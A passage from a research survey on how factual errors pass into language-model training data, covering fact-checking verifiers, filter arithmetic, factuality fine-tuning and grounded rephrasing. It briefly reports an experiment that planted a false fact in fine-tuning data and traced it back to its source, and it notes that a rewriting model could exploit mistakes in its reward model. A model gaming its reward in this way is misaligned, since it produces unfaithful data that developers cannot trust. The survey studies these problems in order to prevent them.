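The definition matters even more for the highest figure in circulation. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found that 74% of 900,000 new pages included AI content. A page that includes AI content can still be mostly human writing, and new pages are only part of what a crawler collects.

These figures don't measure how much of the text is false. Detectors look for patterns in word choice and sentence structure, so they would treat a true biography of Oldenkott and a false one the same way. A business owner may use a model to tidy up a page of correct opening hours, and people publish many false claims without one.

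The number of false claims depends on how accurate each kind of page is. Suppose models write a quarter of all pages, and every page makes the same number of claims. If 4% of the claims on AI-written pages are false, compared with 2% on human-written pages, the AI-written pages contribute 40% of all false claims. If the error rate on AI-written pages is only 1%, they contribute 14%, even though the measured share of AI text is the same.

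### What interrupts the loop

People often take months or years to correct false content. Springer Nature published the paper that the Russian chemist had noticed and retracted it about two years later. When "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in a paper in one of its journals, Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction. The second bixonimania preprint stayed online for 23 months and the *Cureus* article stood for 16, so many web crawls could have saved them. A retraction doesn't remove the copies in those crawls, and the notice is often on a separate page, so a model may train on the article without the notice.

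Automated screening is faster but catches only errors that someone has already noticed. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, checks 130 million articles every week for signs of fraud, which now include the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

Crawl filters mostly select for qualities other than truth. Common Crawl deliberately does little curation and leaves it to the people who use the data (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). Some of them filter heavily, such as Hugging Face, which has released a version of its FineWeb corpus that keeps only pages with high educational value. This would remove a lot of spam, including machine-written spam. But a fake medical paper with an abstract, methods section and table of results looks educational, and might well pass a filter that rejects an accurate but badly written forum post.

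Deleting every page that contains a known false phrase also removes the pages that explain the mistake. Snoswell and colleagues point out that such a filter would delete their own article. The loss may be acceptable for a meaningless phrase, since a model trained on no text about it is unlikely to produce it. But a model trained on data filtered for "bixonimania" would be unable to warn a patient who had read about the disease elsewhere.

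Keeping the corrections in the training data is probably better where there are enough of them. Bixonimania began with two blog posts, two preprints and one journal article that treated it as real. A Wikipedia article and widespread press coverage now describe it as a hoax, so a recent crawl should contain far more text saying the disease is fake than text saying it is real. News stories about the hoax should also do more good than the warning labels tested by Slocum and colleagues, which did little to stop models from believing plausible claims. The labelled documents still presented the false claim at length as fact, while a news story about a hoax is mainly about the claim being false. Nobody has tested this on bixonimania, however, and many of the pages about it quote the chatbots' false answers.

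Debunking depends on publicity, which most errors never receive. *Nature* reported on bixonimania because its inventor had planted it deliberately, and "vegetative electron microscopy" was strange enough for a chemist to notice. If model-written text on a history website wrongly gives a minor crystallographer's birth year as 1908, few readers will notice, because the date looks normal.

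## Tests of claim-by-claim fact checking of training data

To keep a plausible wrong date out of a student model, a developer has to catch it before training. The usual method splits the teacher's text into claims small enough to be true or false on their own, then passes them to a verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person.

### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose a teacher model writes: "Marta Oldenkott was a crystallographer, born on 3 June 1908. She published her first papers in the 1930s and had one of the finest minds of her generation." A language model first splits this into three claims, about her profession, her birth date and her papers. It leaves out the remark about her mind because no source could settle that opinion. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "she" with "the crystallographer Marta Oldenkott", because a search for what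 "she" published would find nothing useful.

Next, a program searches for evidence on each claim, and the verifier compares the claim with the results. If the search finds her papers and her obituary, the verifier should accept the claims about her profession and papers but reject the birth date, since the obituary gives 9 May 1911. The developer can then discard the paragraph, correct the date from the obituary, or drop the date and have a model join the remaining claims. If the sources leave the exact date in doubt, a vaguer claim may be enough. *It's All Training* similarly says that a model does better to answer with the right century than with a precise but wrong date.

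Splitting simple text into claims rarely goes wrong. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted. One misstated the original, and 13 others made no sense without their context. Sentences that connect several facts are harder to split. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a karate victory in 1968 solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't establish that the victory solidified the reputation.

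### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the procedure with *FActScore*. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Judging whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

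They also built an automatic checker. For each system, the best version of the checker estimated the overall score to within two percentage points. It could still be wrong on more than 2% of individual claims, because opposite errors cancel out in the score. If a checker wrongly accepts 100 false claims and wrongly rejects 100 true ones, the score doesn't change, but a filter using those verdicts would keep the 100 false claims and discard the 100 true ones.

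SAFE (2024) used Google Search instead of Wikipedia and added steps to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones. Song and colleagues found that it still extracted statements such as "3.2 is a number". Their alternative, VeriScore, extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute. It reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. It then judges each claim against up to ten search results. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

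These methods are still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor to VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

Newer models have not made the methods very accurate. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, compared them on three benchmarks, the largest with 5,020 sentences from models' answers. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported sentences a method accepts and the share of unsupported sentences it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. VeriScore averaged 58% to 65% with five models, including GPT-5.1. SAFE, which they ran only with the older GPT-4o-mini, averaged 54%. Their own method, ElementCheck, averaged 65% to 70%. It judges simple sentences whole and runs a second search for any part of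 a complex sentence that the first search didn't settle.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmarks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that about 16% of the examples drawn from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of the verifiers.

### What a filter leaves behind

Let f be the share of claims that are false, c the share of false claims that the verifier catches, and w the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. After filtering, the false share is

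$$f' = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-w)}$$

If 10% of 100,000 claims are false, a verifier that catches 80% of the false claims and rejects 5% of the true ones removes 8,000 false claims and 4,500 true ones. Of the 87,500 left, 2,000 are false, or about 2.3%.

Now suppose the verifier has learned half of the false claims as true, perhaps because it trained on the same teacher's text. It accepts those 5,000 and rejects 80% of the other 5,000, so 6,000 false claims remain, or about 6.6% of the accepted claims. More than half of the claims it rejects are now true.

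Running the check again helps much only if the verifier makes different mistakes the second time. If it does, a second pass in the first example would reduce the false share from 2.3% to about 0.5%. In the second example, the verifier would accept the same 5,000 falsehoods again, and the share would fall only from 6.6% to 6.0%.

Wang and colleagues report how often their method accepted supported sentences and rejected unsupported ones on their largest benchmark. The table applies those rates to the same 100,000 claims:

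| Verifier | False claims caught | True claims rejected | False share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one search | 16% | 5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full method | 56% | 13% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.1, full method | 80% | 33% | 3.2% |

With GPT-5.1, the method catches as many false claims as the verifier in the example, but it discards almost 30,000 true ones. These figures are rough, because the benchmark counts a sentence as unsupported if the evidence doesn't settle it, even if the sentence is true. Adding more search results didn't work as well as running a second, targeted search. With twenty results instead of ten, GPT-4o-mini caught only 11% of the unsupported sentences, possibly because the extra results were mostly irrelevant.

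A filter is less efficient when the text is already accurate. If only 1% of the claims were false, the verifier in the first example would reduce that to 0.2%, but 86% of the claims it rejected would be true. Real error rates vary a lot. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a language model judged samples of 10,000 unfiltered synthetic documents and found factual errors in 15.1% of those from a smaller training run and 8.7% of those from a larger one. These are shares of documents, so the share of false claims would be lower unless the judge missed many errors.

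### The true facts that disappear

Search results often don't settle whether a claim is true. When annotators for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. Dropping the inconclusive claims would remove many true ones, but keeping them would let most false claims through, because the developer would remove only the 3% that the results contradict.

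The lost claims are mainly about obscure subjects. Suppose that 9,000 of the 90,000 true claims concern little-known people, and the verifier rejects 32% of those but only 2% of the rest. It still rejects 5% of true claims overall. If the search misses Oldenkott's obituary, the verifier can't confirm either date, and a strict filter would remove 1911 as well as 1908.

Text about obscure subjects also contains more errors before filtering. The share of ChatGPT's claims that Min and colleagues could confirm fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for the rarest. If the other 84% of claims about the rarest people were all false, and a verifier removed 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, more than half of the remaining claims would be false. Current teachers probably make fewer such errors, but the false share after filtering can still be much higher for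 people like Oldenkott than the average.

Even human annotators checking claims against Wikipedia reject some true ones. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, all generated by PerplexityAI, a search-based system. Three were annotation errors, typically because Wikipedia gave the fact somewhere other than the page about the person.

### Choosing a verifier

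Human fact checking is the usual standard, but it is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, so checking 100,000 claims in ChatGPT's biographies would cost about $11,500. When two freelancers checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system had written it. Automatic verifiers are cheaper but can still be slow. The open model that Song and colleagues trained takes about two hours to verify 10,000 claims, so checking a billion would take more than 20 years on one machine.

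A model that checks claims from memory can be far too lenient. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from its own biographies without any sources, it accepted about 90% of them, although people had found support for only 58%. Even if every rejection was correct, it caught only about a quarter of the unsupported claims. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, it accepted 65%. ChatGPT was similarly lenient with text by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, but not with text by PerplexityAI. This would be consistent with a verifier sharing the writer's misconceptions, though PerplexityAI's text also contained fewer errors to miss.

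A model may nevertheless be able to check facts that it can't recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tuned models from four families on 150 invented facts and found that they learned to tell the correct version from a corrupted one before they could state the fact. The same order of learning could make a contaminated verifier more dangerous, because a verifier trained on the false year 1908 might start to accept the claim before a direct question about Oldenkott would reveal the problem.

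A developer can check a claim without sources by turning it into a question, having the teacher model answer it many times and keeping the claim only if most answers agree. This exposes random errors. If a teacher gives 1908 in 40% of its answers and 1911 in 15%, a rule that requires a majority would drop the date. But if the teacher always answers 1908, the date would pass even if it is wrong.

A second model can catch errors that the first one always makes, unless it shares them. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem in several tests and compared three ways of choosing one. On 30 competition problems from 2024, a model that scored the solutions chose a correct one 30% of the time, and Qwen's most common answer was correct 37% of the time. The most common answer among four models from different developers was correct 57% of the time, the maximum possible with those solutions.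 On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the three figures were 44%, 44% and 46%, with a maximum of 49%. Models that share an error also agree on it, which limits how many errors such a panel can remove.

A knowledge graph, like the one Alber and colleagues used to screen medical answers, lets a verifier check a claim without relying on a model's memory. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with a medical graph of 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relations. A language model first turns each claim into two entities and a relation, such as "dry cough", "is a symptom of" and "bronchiectasis". The program then finds the shortest path between the two entities in the graph. It gives the claim a high score if the path is short and its links are similar in meaning to the claim's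 relation. Path length alone can't distinguish a drug that treats a disease from one that is dangerous for people with that disease, because both are one link away from it.

The researchers compared these scores with ratings from 20 British clinicians, who assessed answers to 16 medical questions. The correlation was 0.70, higher than for any other automatic method tested, including FActScore. The method was less reliable at finding the exact mistake. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. The method identified 59% of these claims, and 35% of the claims it flagged were not ones the clinicians had marked. However, the marked claim was among the five lowest-scoring claims in 84% of flawed answers.

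The method can check a claim only if the graph contains all of the claim's entities. It labels other claims "unverifiable" and leaves them out of the overall score. Deleting a fifth of the graph's entities or adding false links made the results worse. A medical graph can't be used to check a crystallographer's birth date, and a general one would help only if it contained the correct date.

The best verifier therefore depends on the subject. Seo and colleagues found that leading language models given a few worked examples in the prompt were among the best verifiers, but were costly to run. Automatic labels can be quite accurate in a narrow field. In *Peerify* (2026), which covers claims made in peer reviews, they matched the consensus of human annotators on 90% of 300 claims.

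### What happens to the student

More accurate training data does not always produce a more accurate student. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, write biographies. By FActScore's measure, 39% of its claims were correct when it wrote from memory, and 55% were correct when it could look up documents first. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on biographies of 500 people written from memory and another on biographies of the same people written with documents. When the two copies wrote about new people without documents, 37.9% of the first copy's claims were correct, compared with 35.7% of the second's.

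The difference was much larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one better than the other. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the better text was a biography written with documents and the worse one was written from memory. It rose to 41.6% when both were written from memory and the better one was the one with the higher FActScore. Lin and colleagues suggest that the biographies written with documents contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to write confidently about things it didn't know. Gekhman and colleagues' results on unknown facts support this explanation.

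Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had already used DPO successfully on text that a model wrote from memory. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people, scored them and paired them up. For a better biography y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ in response to a prompt x, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^{+}) - g(y^{-})\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

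Here π_θ is the model in training and π₀ is the model before DPO, so g(y) measures how much training has raised the probability of a biography y. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to π₀. The loss falls as the better biography becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered text only raises the probability of the text that is left, without comparing it with a worse version.

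One version of the method scored the biographies with FActScore. Another used no sources and measured how consistently a model answered questions about each claim. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on 59 new people:

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| DPO with FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 |
| DPO with consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 |

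FActScore also produced these results, so the first version might have learned only to score well on it, but human ratings make this unlikely. People rated 58% of an earlier Llama model's claims as correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% after DPO with FActScore, a gain about as large as the one FActScore measured.

A more recent experiment separates the effect of checking facts from that of shortening the text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 billion parameters on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. Some training sets used text from Wikipedia, and others used the models' own text after a filter had removed some of the claims. One filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. Another, the internal filter, used a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether a claim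 is true. A third kept claims at random. The researchers kept the number of claims the same in every version. The table shows the results for biographies by Mistral 7B:

| Fine-tuning text | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, Wikipedia filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
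| Own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Random deletion accounts for more than half of the improvement from the Wikipedia filter. It trained the model to write less and decline more often, and a short biography can include only the facts that a model is most likely to get right. Checking the claims added another 16 percentage points.

The student trained on text kept by the internal filter was the most accurate, although that text was less accurate than the text that passed the Wikipedia filter. Its advantage was generally largest for the rarest subjects. The claims the internal filter kept tended to be less detailed, which may be why the model was more likely to have learned them.

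The gain in accuracy came with a large loss of content. The original Mistral model wrote about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography. After training with the internal filter, it wrote about 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported ones, and declined to write 29% of the biographies. The method also can't teach the model new facts, because the filter removes any claim the model doesn't already treat as true.

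All these experiments used text from the student itself or a closely related model. They show that filtering can make a student more accurate, but they don't measure how many errors it would stop a student from inheriting from a different teacher. If the student's pretraining data already contained the false year 1908, for example, the internal filter might keep the teacher's wrong date and reject a correction.

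### Tracing a falsehood to its training examples

If a false claim gets past the filter, the developer may want to find the examples that taught it to the student. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called RepT in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* They fine-tuned three open models on 900 ordinary instructions with answers and 100 examples that all contained the same error. In one version, the symbol for silver was Na instead of Ag, and in another, Korea replaced Canada. The models then made the same error on 78% to 87% of related questions, compared with none after training on clean data.

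RepT describes every training example, and the student's false answer, with a list of numbers that has two parts. One part is the model's internal activity at the last token of the question, which summarises what the question is about. The other is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how that activity would have to change to make the answer more likely. If h is the combined list, the influence of a training example z on a false answer z′ is

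$$I(z, z') = \cos\big(h(z),\, h(z')\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The method ranks all the training examples by this cosine.

Of the 100 highest-ranked examples, 88% to 98% contained the planted error, depending on the model and the error. A random choice would give 10%. The best of six older methods, most of which compare gradients across a model's parameters, reached 34% to 53%. RepT can also highlight single words, such as "Na" in an example about Roman coins, so a developer could correct that word instead of deleting the whole example.

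The test was fairly easy, though. The examples with errors were all about silver or Canada, while the ordinary ones covered many subjects, so a method that merely found examples on the same topic might have done almost as well. A harder test would include many true statements about silver. Retraining without the highest-ranked examples would show whether they had caused the error. RepT also has to run the model on every training example, which is quick for a few thousand but slow for a pretraining corpus. And if the student invented Oldenkott's birth date by itself, RepT would still rank some example first, even though the source was not in the data.

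### Repair after training

Once the developer has found the examples, the cleanest repair is to correct or remove them and retrain the student from a copy saved before it was trained on them. This is practical after a short fine-tuning run but takes a lot of compute after pretraining. The developer can instead train the finished student further on true statements. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, this restored correct answers to direct questions but sometimes left the model unable to use the fact in decisions.

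Preference training can also improve a finished chatbot. When Tian and colleagues applied their method to Llama 2 Chat, the FActScore version cut incorrect claims per biography from 6.4 to 4.1 and slightly increased the number of correct ones. In medical answers, incorrect claims fell only from 5.5 to 5.3. These tests used people and diseases that were not in the training set, so they measure a general tendency to make fewer false statements. They don't show whether the method can remove a particular false belief.

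Removing a false belief depends on how the developer ranks the answers. Human raters may prefer a false answer because it is fluent and confident. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) proposes checking each pair of answers for factual errors and swapping their order when the raters preferred the false one. For Oldenkott, a check against the obituary would rank 1911 above 1908. Ranking answers by the student's own consistency could instead reinforce the error. If the student has learned to answer 1908 every time, that answer gets the highest possible score, and further training would favour it over a biography with the right year.

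## Rewriting real documents compared with free generation

Besides using a verifier to find false claims after a teacher model has written them, developers can change how the teacher writes so that it makes fewer mistakes. They can replace free generation, where the teacher gets only a topic or an instruction and writes from memory, with grounded rephrasing, where it rewrites a real document.

Suppose a developer wants training text about Marta Oldenkott. With free generation, the developer asks the teacher for a short biography, and the teacher writes that she was born on 3 June 1908. With grounded rephrasing, the developer includes her obituary in the prompt, and the teacher turns it into a question about her birth date with the answer 9 May 1911. The teacher is the same in both cases, but in the second it only has to copy the date from the obituary.

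Grounded text can still be false. The obituary may contain a mistake, or the teacher may rewrite it unfaithfully. If e is the share of claims in the source documents that are false, and u is the chance that rewriting turns a true claim into a false one, the false share of the rewritten claims is

$$f = e + (1-e)\,u$$

If e is 2% and u is 3%, f is about 5%. The formula leaves out claims that the teacher adds, drops or corrects. In free generation, f is the teacher's error rate on the topic.

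### Textbooks from memory

Microsoft's phi models, which began in 2023, made free generation well known. Their developers had other models write textbooks and programming exercises, and varied the topic and intended reader to avoid repetitive text. Phi-1.5 had 1.3 billion parameters and trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. According to *It's All Training*, it matched the benchmark scores of much larger models.

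Those scores don't measure how many statements in the textbooks were false. *Continually self-improving AI* notes that Microsoft did not publish the data or the prompts, so outsiders could not count the false statements themselves. Later phi models included selected web text again. The known weakness of the textbook approach was a lack of variety, so this change isn't evidence of factual errors.

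Textbooks also suit free generation unusually well, for two reasons that don't apply to a biography of a little-known scientist. Basic science appears in many documents, so the teacher model has had many chances to learn it, and a developer can test programming exercises by running them.

### New documents about old topics

Some methods fall between the two. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a web corpus for pairs of similar documents and trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write the second document of each pair from the first. They then used this model to write new documents related to other real ones in the corpus, and trained a new model on these together with the real text.

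The new documents keep the topic of the originals but can change the facts. One real page, a review of coffeehouses in San Diego, said the staff of Café Lestat could not make a good espresso. A document generated from it praised the café's "amazing" baristas and added a claim that the city had just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on one avenue.

The error rates of 15.1% and 8.7% in the previous section came from these synthetic documents. The judge, a language model, also checked real web pages. The last column below leaves out documents whose facts it considered impossible to check:

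| Documents | Not checkable | No factual error | Factual error | Errors among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 31.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic, smaller run | 34.4% | 50.5% | 15.1% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, larger run | 31.9% | 59.4% | 8.7% | 12.7% |

The writing model in the larger run was trained on 50 billion tokens of real text instead of 10 billion. Of its documents, 7.8% were unrelated to the original, compared with 25.6% in the smaller run.

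These rates probably leave out many errors about obscure subjects. The judge's prompt contained only the document, without the original or any search results, so the judge had to rely on its own knowledge. It was also instructed to set aside documents about unknown or unverifiable people and things, so it would probably have labeled a false biography of Oldenkott "not checkable".

Despite the errors, the synthetic text improved the new model's answers. In the smaller run, it made up 75 billion of the 200 billion training tokens. Average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks was 50.0%, compared with 47.7% for a model given the same amount of training on repeated real text. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 25.9%. In the larger run, the average rose only from 55.4% to 56.2%. A corpus can contain many false documents and still raise a model's score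 on factual questions. The benchmarks don't show whether the model also learned the false claims, which may concern facts that no benchmark covers.

EntiGraph, which writes about relations between entities, stays closer to its source because the teacher has the original document in the prompt. The researchers used GPT-4 to expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, and read 150 random sentences from the output. About half were subjective, which left only about 70 factual sentences. The source supported 94.4% of these (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%). About four lacked support, though they may still be true.

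This rate is per factual sentence, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for whole documents. If each factual sentence has a 5.6% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a document with 20 of them has a 68% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. *Continually self-improving AI* also warns that these texts may have been easy for GPT-4, and that a teacher might invent more when it writes about something like a research paper.

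### What rephrasing improves

A 2024 paper on a method called WRAP showed that rewriting web pages in a better style helped models memorise their content more than repeating the originals did. Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb extended the approach. BeyondWeb also found that, for a fixed computing budget, rewriting models larger than about 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns. *It's All Training* lists MiniMax, Moonshot AI and NVIDIA among the developers that have since used some form of rephrasing.

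These gains are in memorisation and training efficiency, neither of which is a measure of accuracy. Better memorisation does harm when the rewritten claim is false. The finding about model size also gives developers a reason to use small rewriting models, which may be less faithful to the source documents.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, found that a small model can be very unfaithful to the documents it rewrites unless it is trained for the task. They used a model with about 1 billion parameters to turn web pages into other formats, such as turning a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question and answer. Before further training, only 34.8% of the model's texts were faithful to their sources. This rose to 96.1% after reinforcement learning that rewarded good writing,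 faithfulness and text that the student model had not yet learned. Without the faithfulness reward, it was 55.0%.

The reward for faithfulness came from another small model, which was trained to imitate a larger model's judgements and matched them 95% of the time. A rewriting model trained on such a reward may learn to exploit the smaller model's mistakes. The reward for plain rephrasing, which changes the wording but not the format, was cruder. It required the new text to be similar in meaning to the original, keep its structure and be at most 25% longer. Changing 1911 to 1908 in Oldenkott's obituary would barely affect the similarity, structure or length.

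Yu and Xiong also trained students with up to 2 billion parameters on the original and rewritten pages. The rewritten text was equivalent to 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique data as repeating the originals. They measured this with nine benchmarks, mostly of common sense, language understanding and school science, which do little to test whether a student gets an obscure date right.

### Gaps, guesses and lost details

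A model rewriting medical text can introduce errors even when it has the source document. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) compared 501 medical documents from the web with their rewritten versions. A language model flagged possible inventions, and the researchers reviewed every flag and confirmed most of them. When the source was short or garbled, the rewriting model could make up a fluent account of a patient's illness. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case it reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

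Grounded rephrasing can turn into free generation when the source contains too little information. If a web page gives only Oldenkott's name and profession, but the prompt asks for a full biography, the teacher has to supply a birth date that isn't on the page.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with hospital notes. The models sometimes made up names and dates in place of those removed from the real notes for privacy. The most common error was misunderstanding the clinical context. Models also confused past and recent events and mistook blood pressure readings for breathing rates.

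Most of the claims in the rewritten notes were correct, but many facts from the originals were missing. In the set rewritten by a Llama model, the originals supported 90% of the claims, but the new notes kept only 59% of the original facts. In the set rewritten by a Mistral model, the figures were 97% and 81%. The Llama notes averaged 68 claims each, about seven of them unsupported, and the Mistral notes averaged 105, with about three unsupported.

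For notes longer than 2,000 words, the share of facts kept could fall to 30%. Rewriting a long note one section at a time preserved more facts but also led to more hallucinations.

### When the source contradicts the teacher's memory

A teacher may also have learned something that conflicts with the document. If it has learned that Oldenkott was born in 1908, it might change the obituary's 1911 to 1908. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested how often such conflicts make models unfaithful to the input.

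Researchers collected facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events and made two altered versions. In one, they randomly substituted other real names, places or dates, which usually made the facts false. In the other, they used invented names. They asked nine open models to express each set of facts in one or two sentences, in four languages, without adding or changing anything. Kimi K3 judged the faithfulness of each text on a scale from 1 to 5.

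True facts received an average score of 4.49, and false ones scored only 0.05 lower. For the two largest models, the scores were 4.94 and 4.92. Telling the models to treat the facts as authoritative even if they seemed wrong made almost no difference overall.

Some models did replace the source's value, though. When a source was altered to date the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not been born yet. Correcting a false source in this way would make the training text more accurate, but replacing the source's value would make it less accurate if the source were right and the model's memory wrong.

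The average effect may be small partly because the models often failed to detect the conflict. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify the facts as true, altered or invented, the best model was right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that never learned a different date can't substitute it for the one in the document. The effect may also be small because the task was short and strict. A teacher that expands an obituary into a long biography has more chances to add facts from memory.

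The choice of judge affected the results more than the conflict did. With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gap between true and false facts was 0.18 points, more than three times the first judge's figure, but DeepSeek's scores matched human ratings less closely. The judges' results also differed for small models. According to Kimi K3, these models added unsupported information to 12.8% of their texts when they had classified the facts as invented, compared with 3.6% when they had classified them as true. DeepSeek's figures were 15.7% and 13.0%. A small model might therefore be less reliable when it rewrites text about someone it has never encountered, such as Oldenkott, but the evidence is weak. Error rates for synthetic corpora call for similar caution because they often come from a single judge.

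### A student trained on rewritten Wikipedia

*It's All Training* measures how training on grounded text affects a student model. The company Pleias and university researchers built a synthetic corpus called SYNTH from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about each passage, and another answered them with that passage and a related one in its prompt. About a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a student trained only on confident answers would learn to always answer confidently.

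The researchers trained students on SYNTH alone and asked them what they knew about 500 subjects of the original articles. A language model checked each claim in their answers against the article. Precision is the share of supported claims among those that the article either supported or contradicted:

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH student, 0.6 billion parameters | 42.1% | 11.0% | 79.3% |
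| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 65.7% |
| SYNTH student, 13 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16 billion | 36.9% | 7.6% | 82.9% |

The smaller student was clearly more precise than Qwen3, which had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. The larger student was no more precise than its competitors. The articles confirmed more of its claims than theirs, but also contradicted more and left fewer undecided.

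The test favoured the SYNTH students because it asked about the articles behind their training data. On 600 Wikipedia subjects that were not in SYNTH, the larger student declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% on the first test. When it did answer, its precision fell to 62%. OLMoE, which had trained on a broad web corpus, declined 7% of the time and had a precision of 81%. Grounding the training data in a limited set of documents left gaps in the student's knowledge, and it declined to answer many of the questions that fell in them. The cautious answers in its training data may explain this more than the grounding does.

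The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. The researchers trained another model of the smaller size on the original text of English Wikipedia. That model did much worse on general benchmarks, but they didn't include it in the precision test. The smaller student's advantage over Qwen3 could therefore come from the choice of Wikipedia as much as from the teacher's rewriting.

### One source, many copies

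Rewriting can multiply a source's mistakes. SYNTH's developers generated about 100 questions for each passage, and EntiGraph produced about 350 tokens for every token of its sources. Suppose a developer has a teacher write 100 texts about Oldenkott from her obituary, and the teacher gets the year wrong in 3% of them. If the obituary is right, 97 texts give the correct year, 1911, and the scattered errors should average out in the student. If the obituary misprints the year as 1908, about 97 texts repeat the mistake. The student is then trained on the same error in many different wordings, which is when it is most likely to learn the error and use it in other tasks.

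With free generation, the teacher from the earlier examples would write 1908 in about 40 of 100 texts and 1911 in 15, whatever year the obituary gave. Grounding is therefore much better than free generation if the source is right and worse if it is wrong. Real documents seem to be right more often than synthetic ones. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, far fewer real web pages than synthetic documents contained a detectable error, though the web pages came from a filtered corpus.

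The developer can reduce the risk from a single bad source by having the teacher rewrite several independent documents about the same person. Writing each new version from the original instead of from an earlier rewrite also helps, since errors can build up over successive rewrites.

For some topics the developer has no document to rephrase. The teacher may have learned about these topics from text that the developer can't obtain, so free generation can fill gaps that rephrasing leaves. But the developer has no source to check the generated text against, and has to search for evidence on each claim or accept the teacher's error rate.

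Grounded text is also easier to repair, provided the developer records which document each text came from. If someone finds the misprint in Oldenkott's obituary, the developer can correct the year, delete the 100 texts based on the obituary and have the teacher write new ones. If the teacher had written the texts freely, the developer would have to search the whole corpus for texts that mention her and check each one.
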